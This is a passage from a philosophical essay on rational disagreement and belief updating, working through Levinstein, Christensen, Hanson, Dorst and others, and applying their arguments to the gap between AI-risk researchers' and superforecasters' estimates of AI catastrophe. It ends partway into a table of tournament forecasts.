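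Levinstein uses bets to show how much confidence this can require. Suppose Alice gives each of 500 unrelated claims a credence of 0.6 and Bob gives each 0.4. If he sells her a bet on one of them for 50 cents that pays a dollar if the claim is true, each expects to gain 10 cents. Alice's credence that more than half of the 500 are true is about 0.999996, and Bob's is about 0.000002. Each could stake their life savings on their own side of that question while admitting that the other side would have been just as rational.

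A defender of holding firm might appeal to William James's idea that people can reasonably differ in how they weigh finding truth against avoiding error. That may explain how Alice and Bob came to disagree, but Levinstein points out that Alice still wants to know whether C is true. Since she isn't certain, she should welcome anything that would make her more accurate, and be disappointed if Bob's opinion didn't help.

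The argument shows only that Alice should move somewhat. To show that she and Bob should end up agreeing, Levinstein would need to define what makes two people equally sensitive to the truth, and he thinks there is no obvious definition. Two people can also be equally rational without being equally good guides, since they may have different epistemic standards.

### How far a low figure should move her

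How far Alice should move depends on how strongly she thinks Bob's figure varies with the truth. Suppose she no longer plans to adopt whatever he says, but thinks he would report a low figure with probability 0.6 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.9 if it isn't. If he then reports a low figure, her new credence is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.84 = 14.3 percent.

Other views of Bob lead to very different results:

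| Chance of a low figure if catastrophe is coming | Chance of a low figure if it isn't | Alice's credence after a low figure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 80% | 90% | 18.2% |
| 60% | 90% | 14.3% |
| 40% | 90% | 10.0% |
| 0.43% | 90% | 0.12% |

Alice holds firm only in the top row. To move roughly halfway to the skeptics' median, she would have to think a low figure is a little over twice as likely if no catastrophe is coming than if one is. To move all the way, she would have to think it about 208 times as likely. Levinstein's argument rules out the top row for somebody who takes Bob seriously, but it doesn't show which of the other rows is right.

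At 14.3 percent Alice is immodest again. She now expects her old credence of 20 percent to do worse than her new one by about 0.003, and 0.12 percent to do worse by about 0.020. Before asking Bob, she expected an error of 0.160 if she ignored his answer and 0.143 if she updated on it. She was immodest about 20 percent then, but she still expected to be more accurate if she was willing to change it.

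Bob's low figure doesn't move Alice much, partly because she gave it an 84 percent chance in advance. A high figure would have surprised her and moved her to 50 percent. Similarly, the institute picked the skeptics in the 2023 study for their low forecasts, so a concerned participant who knew this should have learned very little from hearing that her partner on a video call was at 0.1 percent. Participants may also have taken the other camp's views into account before the project began. The small change in the camps' forecasts over eight weeks therefore doesn't show that they were ignoring each other.

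Alice is doing ordinary Bayesian updating, with Bob's report as the evidence. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) extends this approach with a family of rules that match Bayesian updating when the probabilities of the possible reports take a particular simple form.

### Learning that Bob is rational

So far Alice has taken Bob's rationality for granted. Suppose instead that she thinks there is an even chance that he is irrational, in which case he would report a low figure with probability 0.75 whether or not a catastrophe is coming. If he is rational, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.9 as before. Overall, then, she gives a low figure a probability of 0.675 if a catastrophe is coming and 0.825 if it isn't. When he reports one, her credence becomes

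(0.2 × 0.675) / (0.2 × 0.675 + 0.8 × 0.825) = 17.0 percent.

If she then learns that he is rational, she moves on to 14.3 percent. If she learns that he is irrational, she goes back to 20 percent.

| What Alice has learned | Her credence in catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| Bob is rational | 20% |
| Bob reports a low figure | 17.0% |
| Bob reports a low figure and is rational | 14.3% |
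| Bob reports a low figure and is irrational | 20% |

So news that the other side is rational can be a reason to move toward it. But the second row shows that the news has no effect unless Bob reports a figure, because Alice uses the news to decide how much weight to give that figure. If he had reported a high one, the same news would have moved her up from about 32 percent to 50.

The second row depends on the assumption that Bob is equally likely to be rational whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so that his rationality alone is no evidence about catastrophe. Alice could doubt this assumption. She might think that when skeptics reason badly, people take fewer precautions and AI is more dangerous. Then learning that Bob was rational would lower her credence in catastrophe before he reported anything.

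News about her own rationality has a different effect. Suppose Alice put the risk at 20 percent and then realized that she had been badly short of sleep. She thought there was an even chance that her reasoning was unsound, in which case she would put the risk at 10 percent, so she cut her credence to 15. If she learns that her reasoning was sound, she can go back to 20. A skeptic who had raised his credence from 0.12 to 0.5 percent because of a similar worry could go back to 0.12 if he learned the same about his own reasoning, and the two of them would then be further apart.

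This suggests that neither camp can treat the rationality of both as evidence that it is right. A concerned person who learns that she reasoned well can stop worrying that she reasoned badly, and one who learns that the skeptics reasoned well should give their low figures more weight. Neither discovery would be any less likely if her own answer were wrong. Learning only that both camps *can* be rational is less informative than either discovery, since Alice already allowed for that when she gave Bob an even chance.

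### Peers in rationality and peers in accuracy

Alice cares whether Bob is rational only because she thinks rationality makes his figures more accurate. In *Conciliation, Uniqueness and Rational Toxicity*, Christensen uses this kind of connection to defend conciliation. He distinguishes a rationality peer, who is as likely as you are to respond rationally to the evidence, from an accuracy peer, whose opinion you expect to be as accurate as yours. If uniqueness is true, disagreement with a rationality peer suggests that one of you, possibly you, has reasoned badly. Permissivism weakens that reason for conciliating. But disagreement with an accuracy peer suggests that you may be wrong however well you reasoned, just as a thermometer can give you a reason to change your mind about the temperature even though the thermometer isn't rational.

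In Christensen's main example, Bruno and Callie are detectives with long and equally good records. They have usually agreed, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Now they examine the same file and become confident of different suspects. An oracle tells them that permissivism is true and that both responded rationally to the file. Bruno can stop worrying that he has been irrational, but he still knows that Callie is right as often as he is when they disagree, so he should become less confident.

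Whether everybody in Bruno's position must do so depends on how permissive rationality is. Christensen imagines a theory on which any belief is rational if it feels good, and somebody who accepted it could ignore Callie and all other evidence. If rationality requires only coherence and updating by Bayes' rule, Bruno could have started with a prior that led him to conclude Callie got this case wrong. But most permissivists want to exclude bizarre priors, such as those on which current evidence supports Elvis being alive. Christensen thinks they could also exclude priors that dismiss accuracy peers and still leave room for reasonable people to differ.

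Christensen's view is therefore less restrictive than the philosopher Stewart Cohen's. Cohen accepts that two people with the same evidence can rationally have different credences, but he denies that either can rationally keep their own while believing that the other's is also rational. On Christensen's view, Alice can think that Bob's credence is rational but probably less accurate than hers, as long as she gives it some weight.

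If two people have the same evidence, it isn't clear what one can learn from the other's conclusion. Christensen considers two weather forecasters, Dinah and Ella, who have equally good records. Dinah reaches a credence of 0.4 in rain and Ella reaches 0.6 from the same data. The data support only credences from 0.35 to 0.45, and Ella has made a mistake. She has no private information about the weather, and Dinah knows that people sometimes misread data. So the best explanation of Ella's 0.6 may be that she misread the data, which would give Dinah no reason to change her own credence.

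Christensen replies that Dinah could reach that explanation only by relying on her own reading of the data, which is what she and Ella disagree about. Their records give her no reason to trust her reading more than Ella's, so she should set it aside when she judges how reliable Ella is today. She should therefore move to about 0.5, even though the weather data don't support a credence that high. Christensen accepts this result and calls evidence like Ella's disagreement "rationally toxic", because the most reasonable response to it violates some other ideal of rationality. Even if the oracle told Dinah that her original 0.4 was rational, she would still have a reason to move, because Ella's forecasts are accurate as often as hers.

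This is persuasive for forecasters with long records. Alice and Bob have no record on AI catastrophe, so Alice would have to judge Bob's accuracy from indirect signs, such as how intelligent, careful and well informed he is. Christensen thinks these signs are good enough to count many people as accuracy peers. But somebody could have all of them and still be poor at judging unprecedented events, which may be why Alice would settle for the third row of the table instead of going halfway.

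### Does deferring to rationality leave only one rational view?

Levinstein's first argument doesn't threaten permissivism, because Alice can move to 14.3 percent and still regard 0.12 percent as rational. His second argument does threaten it. It starts with a hypothetical person, Carol, who is certain that her own credences are irrational. She then learns that one particular set of credences is rational, without knowing which others are. Switching to that set looks better than keeping credences she knows are irrational or trying others that may or may not be rational. Levinstein needs only one possible person who should switch, whichever set she learns about, so he doesn't claim that everybody in Carol's position should.

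Now suppose that Alice's and Bob's credences are both rational, and that Carol is this person. If she first learns that Alice's are rational, she switches to them. When she then learns that Bob's are rational too, she ends up with the credences Alice would have after learning the same thing. If she learns about Bob first, she ends up with the credences Bob would have after learning about Alice. The order shouldn't matter, because she has learned the same two facts either way. So Alice and Bob can rationally disagree only until they learn that both of their starting points are rational, after which they must have the same credences.

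Permissivists can reject the principle that Carol must switch. Meacham notes in *Deference and Uniqueness* that Levinstein presented the argument without endorsing it, and objects that the principle turns a permission into an obligation. Someone who has to bet on a fair coin at even odds may choose either heads or tails. If she had to do whatever she thought permissible, she would have to choose both. Likewise, Carol may be allowed to adopt Alice's credences and also allowed to adopt Bob's, without having to adopt either. In that case, it doesn't follow that Alice and Bob must agree.

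Thorstad makes a similar point with two drowning men, only one of whom you have time to save. You may save either one, but nobody concludes that you must save both. He adds that deferring to a whole set of credences can be absurd. Suppose a believer is sure that her views about God are rational but unsure about her views on cooking lasagna. If she learns that an atheist is rational about everything, she might have to change her mind about God to improve her cooking.

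In the blog post *Deferring to rationality* (2020), Pettigrew argues that the drowning example doesn't quite answer Levinstein, because Carol is already certain that she is irrational. Suppose you intend to save neither man, and you know that this is wrong. You then learn that it is permissible to save James, but you learn nothing about saving John, and you have to act at once. You should save James. It may seem that Carol should likewise adopt the one set of credences she knows is rational.

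Pettigrew thinks she needn't, because although every moral action is better than every immoral one, some rational credences are worse than some irrational ones. Suppose Carol has a credence of 0.1 in catastrophe and 1 in no catastrophe, which is incoherent because the two add up to 1.1. She learns that credences of 0.95 and 0.05 are rational. If no catastrophe happens, her own credences have a total squared error of 0.01, and the rational ones have an error of 1.805. She is almost sure that no catastrophe will happen, so it would be odd to insist that she become almost certain that one will. She can fix the small flaw in her own credences without reversing her opinion.

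Carol may not be obliged to switch even to credences that are guaranteed to be more accurate than hers. Suppose she knows that the right measure of accuracy is either squared or absolute error, but not which. She learns that credences of 0.05 in catastrophe and 0.95 in no catastrophe are rational and certain to be more accurate than hers. By absolute error they would only tie with hers, so squared error must be the right measure. She can then work out that any credence in catastrophe from about 0.049 to 0.07, with the remainder in no catastrophe, is also certain to be more accurate than hers. She is free to choose any of these. By learning that one set of credences is rational, she has learned something about what makes credences rational, and that may lead her to a different set.

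Levinstein had anticipated permissivists who think that rational credences merely lack a certain defect. He accepted that they would reject his principle, but thought that many others would want rationality to be a virtue that makes an opinion worth having simply because it is rational. Pettigrew's examples are a good reason to give up that stronger idea, at least for somebody who values credences only for their accuracy. In the AI debate, giving it up means that a neutral observer who learned that 0.12 percent was rational would not have to adopt that credence, and neither would Alice.

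### Being drawn to a view as evidence for it

Levinstein suggested another way for permissivists to keep the deference principle. Carol knows only that two sets of credences are rational. Alice also knows that she looked at both and was drawn to one. If her inclinations are a better guide than chance, being drawn to it is evidence for the view she chose. Bob can say the same about his inclinations, so they may differ even if each knows that the other is rational.

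Some gamblers and weather forecasters have inclinations of this kind. The gamblers are good at picking horses without being able to explain how, and the forecasters do better than others with the same data. Levinstein also describes two children, Max and Eve, who bet their lunch money on how other children and physical objects will behave. Max starts with perfectly rational credences but knows little about the world. Eve starts with strong opinions that she has no evidence for, but evolution has made them accurate. She keeps winning, and eventually Max should defer to her, although he is more rational.

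Levinstein offers this as a sketch, not a full defense, and it can also work against Alice. If she discovered that somebody had programmed her with a rational view picked at random, her attraction to that view would no longer be evidence for it. And even if evolution gave people good instincts about falling objects and angry playmates, there were no AI catastrophes to shape their instincts about AI risk. So somebody who relies on an inclination toward 20 percent, or toward 0.12 percent, needs another reason to think it tracks the truth.

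### Where the priors came from

The economist Robin Hanson had made a similar point nine years earlier by asking people to consider where their priors came from. In his example, you strongly believe that fleas sing, then learn that this belief came from an experiment that altered people's brains to give them odd beliefs. You would probably think it irrational to keep believing it. It may be just as irrational to be more optimistic than your sister because you happened to inherit different genes.

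In the usual mathematical models, each person's prior is simply given, so nobody can have doubts about where it came from. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, adds an imaginary earlier stage at which people don't yet know which priors nature will give them. At that stage each person has a "pre-prior", which covers both events in the world and the ways in which people might come to have their priors. Hanson then proposes a condition that he calls pre-rationality. If you start with your pre-prior and learn which priors nature gave to everybody, you should end up with exactly the prior you have. For Alice, this means that

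P(C | Alice gets her prior and Bob gets his) = Alice's prior probability of C.

So once Alice takes her own prior into account, Bob's gives her no further information about C. Levinstein's third step has the same form, but Hanson's result also covers cases in which the priors might have been assigned differently. Suppose Alice's prior gives catastrophe 20 percent and Bob's gives it 0.12 percent, and consider the case in which the two were swapped. By the same condition, Alice's probability of catastrophe given the swap must be 0.12 percent. She therefore has to believe that catastrophe is 167 times as likely if she is the worried one as it is if Bob is. If she thinks the swap would make no difference to how dangerous AI is, pre-rationality requires the two priors to agree.

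Hanson's own example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite. Each has to believe that nature would have given him a different prior only where a different size of universe was more likely, and that the other astronomer's prior isn't correlated with the universe's size in this way. They can't believe this if they think their priors come from ordinary genetic inheritance. Children inherit their parents' genes at random, by the same rules for everyone, and no gene for optimism is more common in a universe where optimism is correct. Hanson thinks standard accounts of how children pick up beliefs from adults don't help much either.

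So two people who meet Hanson's condition and have different priors must also disagree about where those priors came from. This result still holds if they reason from shared background information. They can also disagree because they know different things, but that disagreement comes from their information, not their priors.

The weak point is the condition itself, because nobody was ever at the earlier stage. A permissivist such as Schoenfield, who thinks people can judge their standards only by using them, may see no reason to answer to a point of view from before she had any standards. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Hanson's result "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration. Still, anyone who rejects the condition has to explain why she should give up the belief about fleas but keep a prior about AI that she also got by luck.

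A member of either camp who accepts Hanson's requirement could try to meet it by explaining why her side's temperament is the reliable one. A safety researcher might say that people who take unusual arguments seriously tend to notice new dangers early, and a superforecaster might say that people who distrust such arguments avoid many false alarms. But to meet the requirement, the researcher would have to believe the stronger claim that she would have been less inclined to take such arguments seriously if AI had been less dangerous. Nothing known about how people acquire their temperaments makes that likely.

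## Dorst's word puzzles: rational steps that drive people apart

People's views about AI risk may owe less to their priors, whose origins Hanson asked about, than to later years of reading and talking with colleagues. Someone can guess that she will come to worry more if she takes a job among safety researchers, and less if she joins a group of skeptical forecasters.

On the usual Bayesian picture, rational people can't make such guesses about how their own opinions will shift. A coherent person's credence today must equal the average she expects to have later. This rule, which philosophers call Reflection, also applied to the conditional forecasts in the 2023 study. If she expects a year in the new job to raise her credence from 20 percent to an average of 30, it should already be 30.

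Dorst argues in *Rational Polarization* (2023) that people break this rule all the time and can be rational when they do. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school. He had no opinion on whether some sentences are true purely because of what they mean. Most Oxford students thought so and most Harvard students didn't. His choice of university was no evidence either way, but once he had chosen, he could predict what he would come to believe. Dorst tells a similar story about himself and a friend, Dan. When one left for a liberal university and the other for a bar job in a rural town, both were unsure whether guns increase safety, but both could have foreseen how their opinions would diverge.

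Other models already show that two rational people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence, but in those models only an observer who knows more than they do can predict this.

### When a failed search is hard to interpret

In Dorst's word puzzles, you see a few letters and some blanks, such as P_A_ET, and have seven seconds to decide whether an English word fits. If you think of PLANET, you know that one does. If you think of nothing, you don't know how much to doubt that a word fits, because you may be missing an obvious one. Dorst calls evidence ambiguous when a person is rightly unsure what it supports.

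Haley is about to see a puzzle that depends on the toss of a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a word fits, and if it lands tails, none does. She finds half of the words that exist. The standard Bayesian model and Dorst's model give her these credences in heads:

| What happens | Probability | Standard model | Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word fits | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A word fits but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
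| She finds a word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 (58%) |

In the standard model, when a search fails, she learns only that it failed, so her credence falls to 1/3 whether or not a word fits. Her average credence stays at one half, as Reflection requires. In Dorst's model, letters that fit a word tend to look "word-like", and she can respond to this without being certain she has seen it. On average, her credence then rises a lot if the coin landed heads and falls a little if it landed tails, so before she starts, she expects it to rise.

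This makes her more accurate whatever happens. At 50 percent, her squared error is certain to be 0.25. Afterwards it is zero if she finds a word and 0.11 if she doesn't, so her expected error is 0.083. Under the standard model, the expected error is 0.167.

Dorst requires more of a rational change of view than a better squared error. Before the change, Haley must prefer to let her later credences make any decision for her, whatever the stakes. *Deference Done Better* showed that, when these ideas are made precise in a natural way, this condition is equivalent to expecting the later credences to be at least as accurate on every reasonable measure. Meeting the condition also means that no bookmaker could use the change to guarantee her a loss. Dorst proves that when the evidence is unambiguous, a change of view meets the condition if and only if it obeys Reflection. When the evidence is ambiguous,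 any change that meets the condition violates Reflection.

Haley expects to end up at 58 percent on average, but she expects that moving there now would make her slightly less accurate. By her estimate, a fixed credence of 58 percent has an error of 0.257, compared with 0.25 for her current credence. Her later credence does better only because it varies with the outcome, like that of the weather forecaster's colleague at the window.

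The weak point is the middle row of the table. If Haley knew that her credence was 2/3 and was sure that she had reacted rationally, she could work out that a word fits. So the model works only if she doubts her own rationality. A standard Bayesian would say that she should treat her impression of how word-like the letters are as evidence, even if it is often wrong. Her credence would then not drift predictably. Dorst replies that she can't even be certain which impression she had. He thinks his critics assume that anyone who can tell two situations apart at all can do so with certainty.

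### The experiment

Dorst tried the puzzles on audiences at seven talks, and at six of them opinions split in the direction he predicted. He then recruited 250 English speakers through Prolific and excluded 25 who failed attention checks. Each participant received evidence about four coin tosses. "Headsers", like Haley, saw solvable puzzles if the coin landed heads, and "Tailsers" saw solvable puzzles if it landed tails.

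A failed search is both weak and ambiguous evidence, so Dorst needed a comparison in which the evidence was weak but clear. Other participants saw a marble drawn from an urn. For Headsers in this group, the urn held one black marble and one of another color if the coin landed heads, and no black marble if it landed tails. A black marble therefore proved heads. Any other marble was weak evidence for tails, but it was clear evidence, because probability theory gives a definite credence of 1/3 in heads.

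| Evidence | Headsers' average credence in heads | Tailsers' average credence in heads | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles | 57.7% | 36.3% | 21.4 |
| Marbles | 54.6% | 48.1% | 6.5 |

The word puzzles clearly drove people further apart than the marbles did. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between the two gaps runs from 7.2 to 22.6 points. The split also arose as Dorst expected, with Headsers' average credence in heads rising to 67.4 percent when a word fitted and staying close to 50 when none did.

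The evidence for two of his predictions was weaker. Headsers who saw word puzzles ended up only slightly more confident of heads than Headsers who saw marbles, and the difference wasn't statistically significant in the analysis he had planned. The second result matters more because it bears on the middle row of the table. If people pick up on hints, those who miss a word should be more confident that one exists than those whose letters fit no word. Among participants who said they had found nothing, average confidence was 42 percent when there was a word and 39 percent when there wasn't, a difference that could easily be chance. Many who claimed to have found a word weren't very confident of it, so Dorst tried counting a word as found only if the participant was 100 percent confident. The averages were then 52 and 45 percent, a statistically significant difference, but he hadn't planned this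 test in advance.

The evidence that participants became more accurate is also weak. Dorst reports that Headsers' squared error fell from 0.250 to 0.167, but he calculates this from the group's average credence. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 30 points. Including this spread raises the average squared error of an individual answer to about 0.25, which is what participants would have scored by staying at 50 percent.

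The experiment shows that failed searches can push two groups apart, but not that the participants were reasoning well. People who lowered their confidence too little after a failed search would produce much the same averages. Dorst also notes that he predicted the split himself. He didn't test whether the participants could have predicted it.

### From one puzzle to a hundred

Small drifts from 50 to 58 percent accumulate over many puzzles. Suppose Haley does 100 puzzles and they go as she would expect: a word fits in 50 of them, and she finds 25 of those words. Her average credence in heads is now 58 percent. Because the tosses are independent, she is about 97 percent confident that more than half of the coins landed heads. Thomas, a Tailser who had the same coins, is only about 1.5 percent confident of this. Both began at 46 percent (slightly under half, because an exact tie is possible),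 and both could have predicted roughly where each would end up.

Haley has done well on the individual puzzles. Her squared errors for the 100 tosses add up to 8.3, down from 25 at the start. But she is now almost certain of something false, because exactly half of the coins landed heads.

A series of steps could not end like this if each were an improvement in the strictest sense. With enough puzzles, Haley is nearly sure at the outset that she will end up nearly certain that most of the coins landed heads. She thinks there is about an even chance that most of them did not, so she expects her final credence to have an error of almost 0.5, against 0.25 for her current one. Dorst proves that if every step met his full condition, the whole series would meet it too. The series does not, so at least one step must fail the condition.

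He therefore weakens the condition so that Haley only has to expect her credences to become more accurate about the questions she should care about. Here, those are how the searches went and how the coins landed. She doesn't care about the letters, and forgets them after each puzzle. Forgetting them doesn't change her credences about the coins, but it ends the ambiguity because she has nothing left to reexamine. If she was at 2/3, it is now rational for her to stay there, even if 2/3 was originally a mistake. She can then start the next puzzle without any doubt about the last one.

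Every step then meets the weaker condition, because just before each one, Haley expects it to leave her credences about the coins at least as accurate as they are. But she never expects this of the whole series. At the start, she wants to do the first puzzle without going on to the second. Once she has finished the first and forgotten its letters, she wants to do the second too.

How much this vindicates her depends on which questions she should care about. Dorst conjectures that the series would fail if each step also had to make her more accurate about which credences are rational. He sees no reason to require this of someone who wants to know about coins. But someone who knows her credences will drift seems to have a good reason to care about which credences are rational, since being more accurate about that would help her correct her own.

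When Haley and Thomas compare their conclusions, neither has much reason to change their mind. Haley expected Thomas to end up doubtful whichever way most of the coins fell, so his doubt tells her very little. In Levinstein's argument, Alice could ignore Bob's opinion only if she held a similar view of him, and Haley has grounds for her view of Thomas. They could narrow the gap by telling each other which words they found, but they would have to remember dozens of them.

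### Looking for flaws in the other side's case

Dorst thinks that looking for a flaw in a political argument is similar to solving a word puzzle. If you find a flaw, you know what to think of the argument, but if you don't, you may have missed one.

Suppose somebody is 25 percent confident that guns increase safety and reads a study supporting that claim. She thinks the study is as likely as not to be flawed. Her confidence should be 20 percent if it is and 30 percent if it isn't. In one of Dorst's examples, she ends up at 20 percent if she finds a flaw, about 23 percent if she misses one, and about 27 percent if there is none. The average is 24.2 percent, so she can expect her confidence to fall by 0.8 percentage points if she examines the study. Someone who examines studies on the other side can expect to move the other way.

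Psychologists have often found that people spend longer looking for flaws in evidence against their own views. The philosopher Thomas Kelly argued in 2008 that this is a sensible use of limited time, since surprising results deserve more attention. But he thought it could rationally drive people's views apart only if they didn't realize they were being selective. Someone who knows she has examined only one side should expect to find flaws only on that side, and should take it seriously when she finds none.

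Dorst thinks people can diverge rationally even when they know what they are doing. People tend to be better at finding flaws in arguments they disagree with, partly because learning to defend a view means learning to answer objections to it. A search for flaws that is more likely to succeed is also less likely to end in ambiguity. So someone with time to examine only one of two conflicting studies can often expect to gain more accuracy by choosing the one she disagrees with. In Dorst's simulations, people who chose studies this way moved apart if they were good at finding different flaws. But people choosing a policy for life would expect to be more accurate if they examined both sides equally.

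Dorst suggests that the groups can begin to differ because of the arguments people happen to hear, since a good argument is often easier to recognize as good than a bad one is to recognize as bad. In one example, someone who is 50 percent confident in a conclusion hears an argument for it that is equally likely to be good or bad. If the argument is good, she becomes 90 percent confident that it is good, but if it is bad, her confidence that it is good falls only to 40 percent. She can therefore expect her credence in the conclusion to rise to 53 percent. Dorst calls this part of his account speculative, and it applies mainly to people who listen passively. In his model, someone who always looked for flaws and always found any that existed could expect no drift in her credence.

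### Doubting a credence and still expecting it to do best

All of this depends on people doubting that their credences are rational. Like the forecaster who had slept badly, they can still be immodest. *A modesty proposal* (Carr 2019) gives an example in which even a perfectly rational person should have such doubts. Jane has a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis when a reliable friend tells her that somebody has almost certainly drugged her tea. The drug makes people's credences too high or too low for their evidence, and nobody can feel its effects. In fact her tea is fine and her credence is rational, but she can't know that. She has no more reason to raise her credence than to lower it, so she can keep it.

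The example of an unmarked clock makes the doubt more precise. Timothy Williamson used it in work on what people can know about their own knowledge. David Christensen, and Adam Elga in 2013, used it to argue against the tempting rule that your credence should equal the credence you expect to be rational. In Carr's version, the minute hand moves in one-minute jumps and Jane can't see exactly where it points. Whatever the time is, her evidence leaves open only that minute and the ones on either side. At 4:21 she gives a third of her credence each to 4:20, 4:21 and 4:22. But if the time were 4:20, her evidence would have left open 4:19, 4:20 and 4:21. So she is only 1/3 confident that her evidence is what it actually is.

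Now consider whether the hand is at an even minute. Jane's credence is 2/3, since two of her three possibilities are even. That is the credence her evidence supports if the time is 4:21, but if it is 4:20 or 4:22, her evidence supports only 1/3. So she expects the rational credence to be 4/9 on average, and the tempting rule tells her to move there. She has good reason not to:

| Credence in an even minute | Squared error that Jane expects |
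|---|---|
| Her own, 2/3 | 0.22 |
| A fixed 4/9 | 0.27 |
| The rational one, whatever it is | 0.44 |

The last figure is high because, in all three cases, the credence that her evidence supports leans the wrong way. Elga's solution was to change the rule so that people defer to the credence that would be rational for someone who also knew which credences were rational. Someone who knew that their evidence left open 4:19 to 4:21 could work out that the time was 4:20. With that information, the rational credence in an even minute would be 1 at 4:20, 0 at 4:21 and 1 at 4:22. The average is 2/3, which is the credence Jane already has.

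The clock also shows that ambiguity doesn't always help. Before Jane looked, her credence in an even minute was one half, with an error of 0.25. Looking raises the error to 0.44 whatever the time is, so her change of view fails Dorst's condition, whereas Haley's change of view on a single puzzle meets it. McCutcheon (2018), in *Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock*, objects that ideal reasoners make only random errors, not systematic ones, and that Christensen's and Elga's criticisms therefore fail. But Jane's error about even minutes seems systematic, since looking always moves her credence away from the truth.

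Carr argues that such doubt is hard to allow at all in theories that derive rationality from the pursuit of accuracy. In a leading theory, from Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, a plan sets a credence for each possible body of evidence, and the best plan is the one with the highest expected accuracy. Each minute gives Jane different evidence, so the best plan would make her certain of the exact time. She can't carry it out, because she can't tell which evidence she has. Carr proposes separating the evidence that guides Jane from the facts about what evidence she has. Jane can be unsure of those facts, just as she can be unsure what evidence somebody else has. The best plan can then be one that gives each of the three minutes a credence of a third. Carr offers this as a first step, and it permits self-doubt without requiring it. Critics of Dorst's model could reject Carr's proposal for the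 same reason they reject the middle row of Haley's table, which is that both depend on people being able to respond to evidence they can't fully identify.

### Learning how a view arose

A person can expect her credence to be more accurate than any other number she can name and still learn that she may have formed it badly. Suppose a teacher has marked a pile of essays and then learns that she unconsciously favors students from her home town by about five points on average. She rereads the essays and her marks still look right. She should lower those students' marks anyway, because they would probably look right to her whether or not she was biased. What she learned is higher-order evidence, because it is about how well she judged the essays rather than about the essays themselves.

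Schoenfield (2025), in *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat*, discusses a starker case. A pilot thinks there is a 50 percent chance that she has enough fuel to reach Los Angeles. After studying her gauges, she becomes confident that she does. Ground control then warns her that she is probably short of oxygen, and that pilots in this state do no better than chance at interpreting their gauges. In fact she has enough oxygen and has reasoned well, but many philosophers think she should still go back to 50 percent.

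This seems right, but it fits badly with the idea that people should follow the plan with the highest expected accuracy. Before takeoff, the pilot didn't think the state of her brain would affect what the gauges meant. If they would support a credence of 0.9 one way or the other, her best plan was to follow them even after a warning, with an expected error of 0.09. Retreating to 50 percent has a higher expected error, 0.25. But a pilot who really is short of oxygen and tries to follow the gauges is as likely to read them backwards as correctly, which raises her expected error to 0.41, so she would do better to retreat.

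A natural solution is for the pilot to treat her reasoning as an instrument, like a thermometer. If she learns that it does no better than chance, she should ignore its reading and return to her earlier credence. Schoenfield argues that this fails when the instrument is supposed to show what it is rational to believe. The pilot judged that the gauges support a conclusion by themselves. If they support it only in combination with that judgment, the judgment is false. Schoenfield tentatively suggests distinguishing the credence a person has at a glance from the one she would reach after careful thought. The pilot can then form her quick credence by treating the result of careful thought as an instrument reading, without being uncertain about what is rational.

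Dorst thinks it is incoherent to say "guns decrease safety, but it is irrational for me to believe that", and he isn't willing to give up the belief. If each step toward it was rational, he can keep it, admit that his views were predictable, and still regard his old friends as rational.

Haley's position differs from the pilot's. She knew from the start how the puzzles would affect her, and her judgment on each one was much better than chance, so she has no reason to become less confident about the individual coins. But her confidence that most of the coins landed heads is almost no evidence that they did, since with enough puzzles she would have become nearly certain of it whether or not it was true. The reasoning that returns the pilot to 50 percent also implies that Haley should return to about 50 percent on that question.

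Dorst replies that Haley has no rational way to get there, because she doesn't know which of her credences are too high and expects to lose accuracy by lowering any particular one. But the teacher doesn't know which essays she misjudged either, and she can still subtract five points. Haley knows she finds half of the words that exist, and she found 25, so there were probably about 50. If she lowers all her credences of 2/3 to 54 percent and all those of 1/3 to 23 percent, she expects 50 heads, which is correct, and her total squared error falls from 8.3 to 7.9.

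Dorst's simple model can't allow this correction. Haley has a credence of 2/3 only when a word fits, so if she could adjust those credences at will, she could turn them all into certainty. Dorst assumes her only options are to keep her old credence, adopt some fixed one, or accept the ambiguous change. But real people's credences are much noisier than Haley's, so people can infer less from them and can discount them roughly, as the teacher does. So the fact that each step was rational is a good reason to keep one's judgments about particular arguments, but not to keep full confidence in a conclusion one would have reached anyway.

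### Whether this happened to the AI camps

Dorst doesn't apply his model to AI risk, and it is a conjecture that the model explains the two camps. The debate does have some of the features the model requires. The probability of catastrophe depends on many arguments, a lot of them hard to assess, and people in each camp have probably had more practice at answering the other side's arguments than their own.

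The 2023 study gives little support for the conjecture. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't follow participants from before they had views about AI, and they didn't test whether either camp was better at finding flaws in the other's arguments. They attribute the gap between the camps mainly to different priors. The gap also didn't widen over eight weeks of examining opposing arguments, as the concerned group's median fell and the skeptics' barely moved. This isn't strong evidence against the conjecture, because participants discussed their reasons in detail with the other side, which Dorst expects to reduce disagreement, and most of them had probably drifted apart years earlier.

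If the conjecture is true, both camps have a reason to discount their numbers, but it is hard to say by how much. The teacher knows the size of her bias, and Haley knows how often she finds words. But a safety researcher who suspects that her job moved her estimate to 20 percent would need to know what she thought before she started it, and how much the job would have changed her estimate if AI were safe. A superforecaster whose estimate is 0.12 percent would need to know how much his circle would have changed it if AI were dangerous.

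## The 2022 forecasting tournament: what track records add

A safety researcher can check how her earlier forecasts turned out, even though she can't rerun her career to find out how much it changed her estimate. Every coherent person passes Lewis's test of immodesty, but a good track record is harder to achieve, because when two people give different probabilities to the same event, only one can score better once the outcome is known.

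The most relevant record comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 event that later supplied the skeptics for the 2023 study.

### What 169 forecasters expected

The tournament ran from June through October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, and the others were experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win money for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives these medians:

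| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
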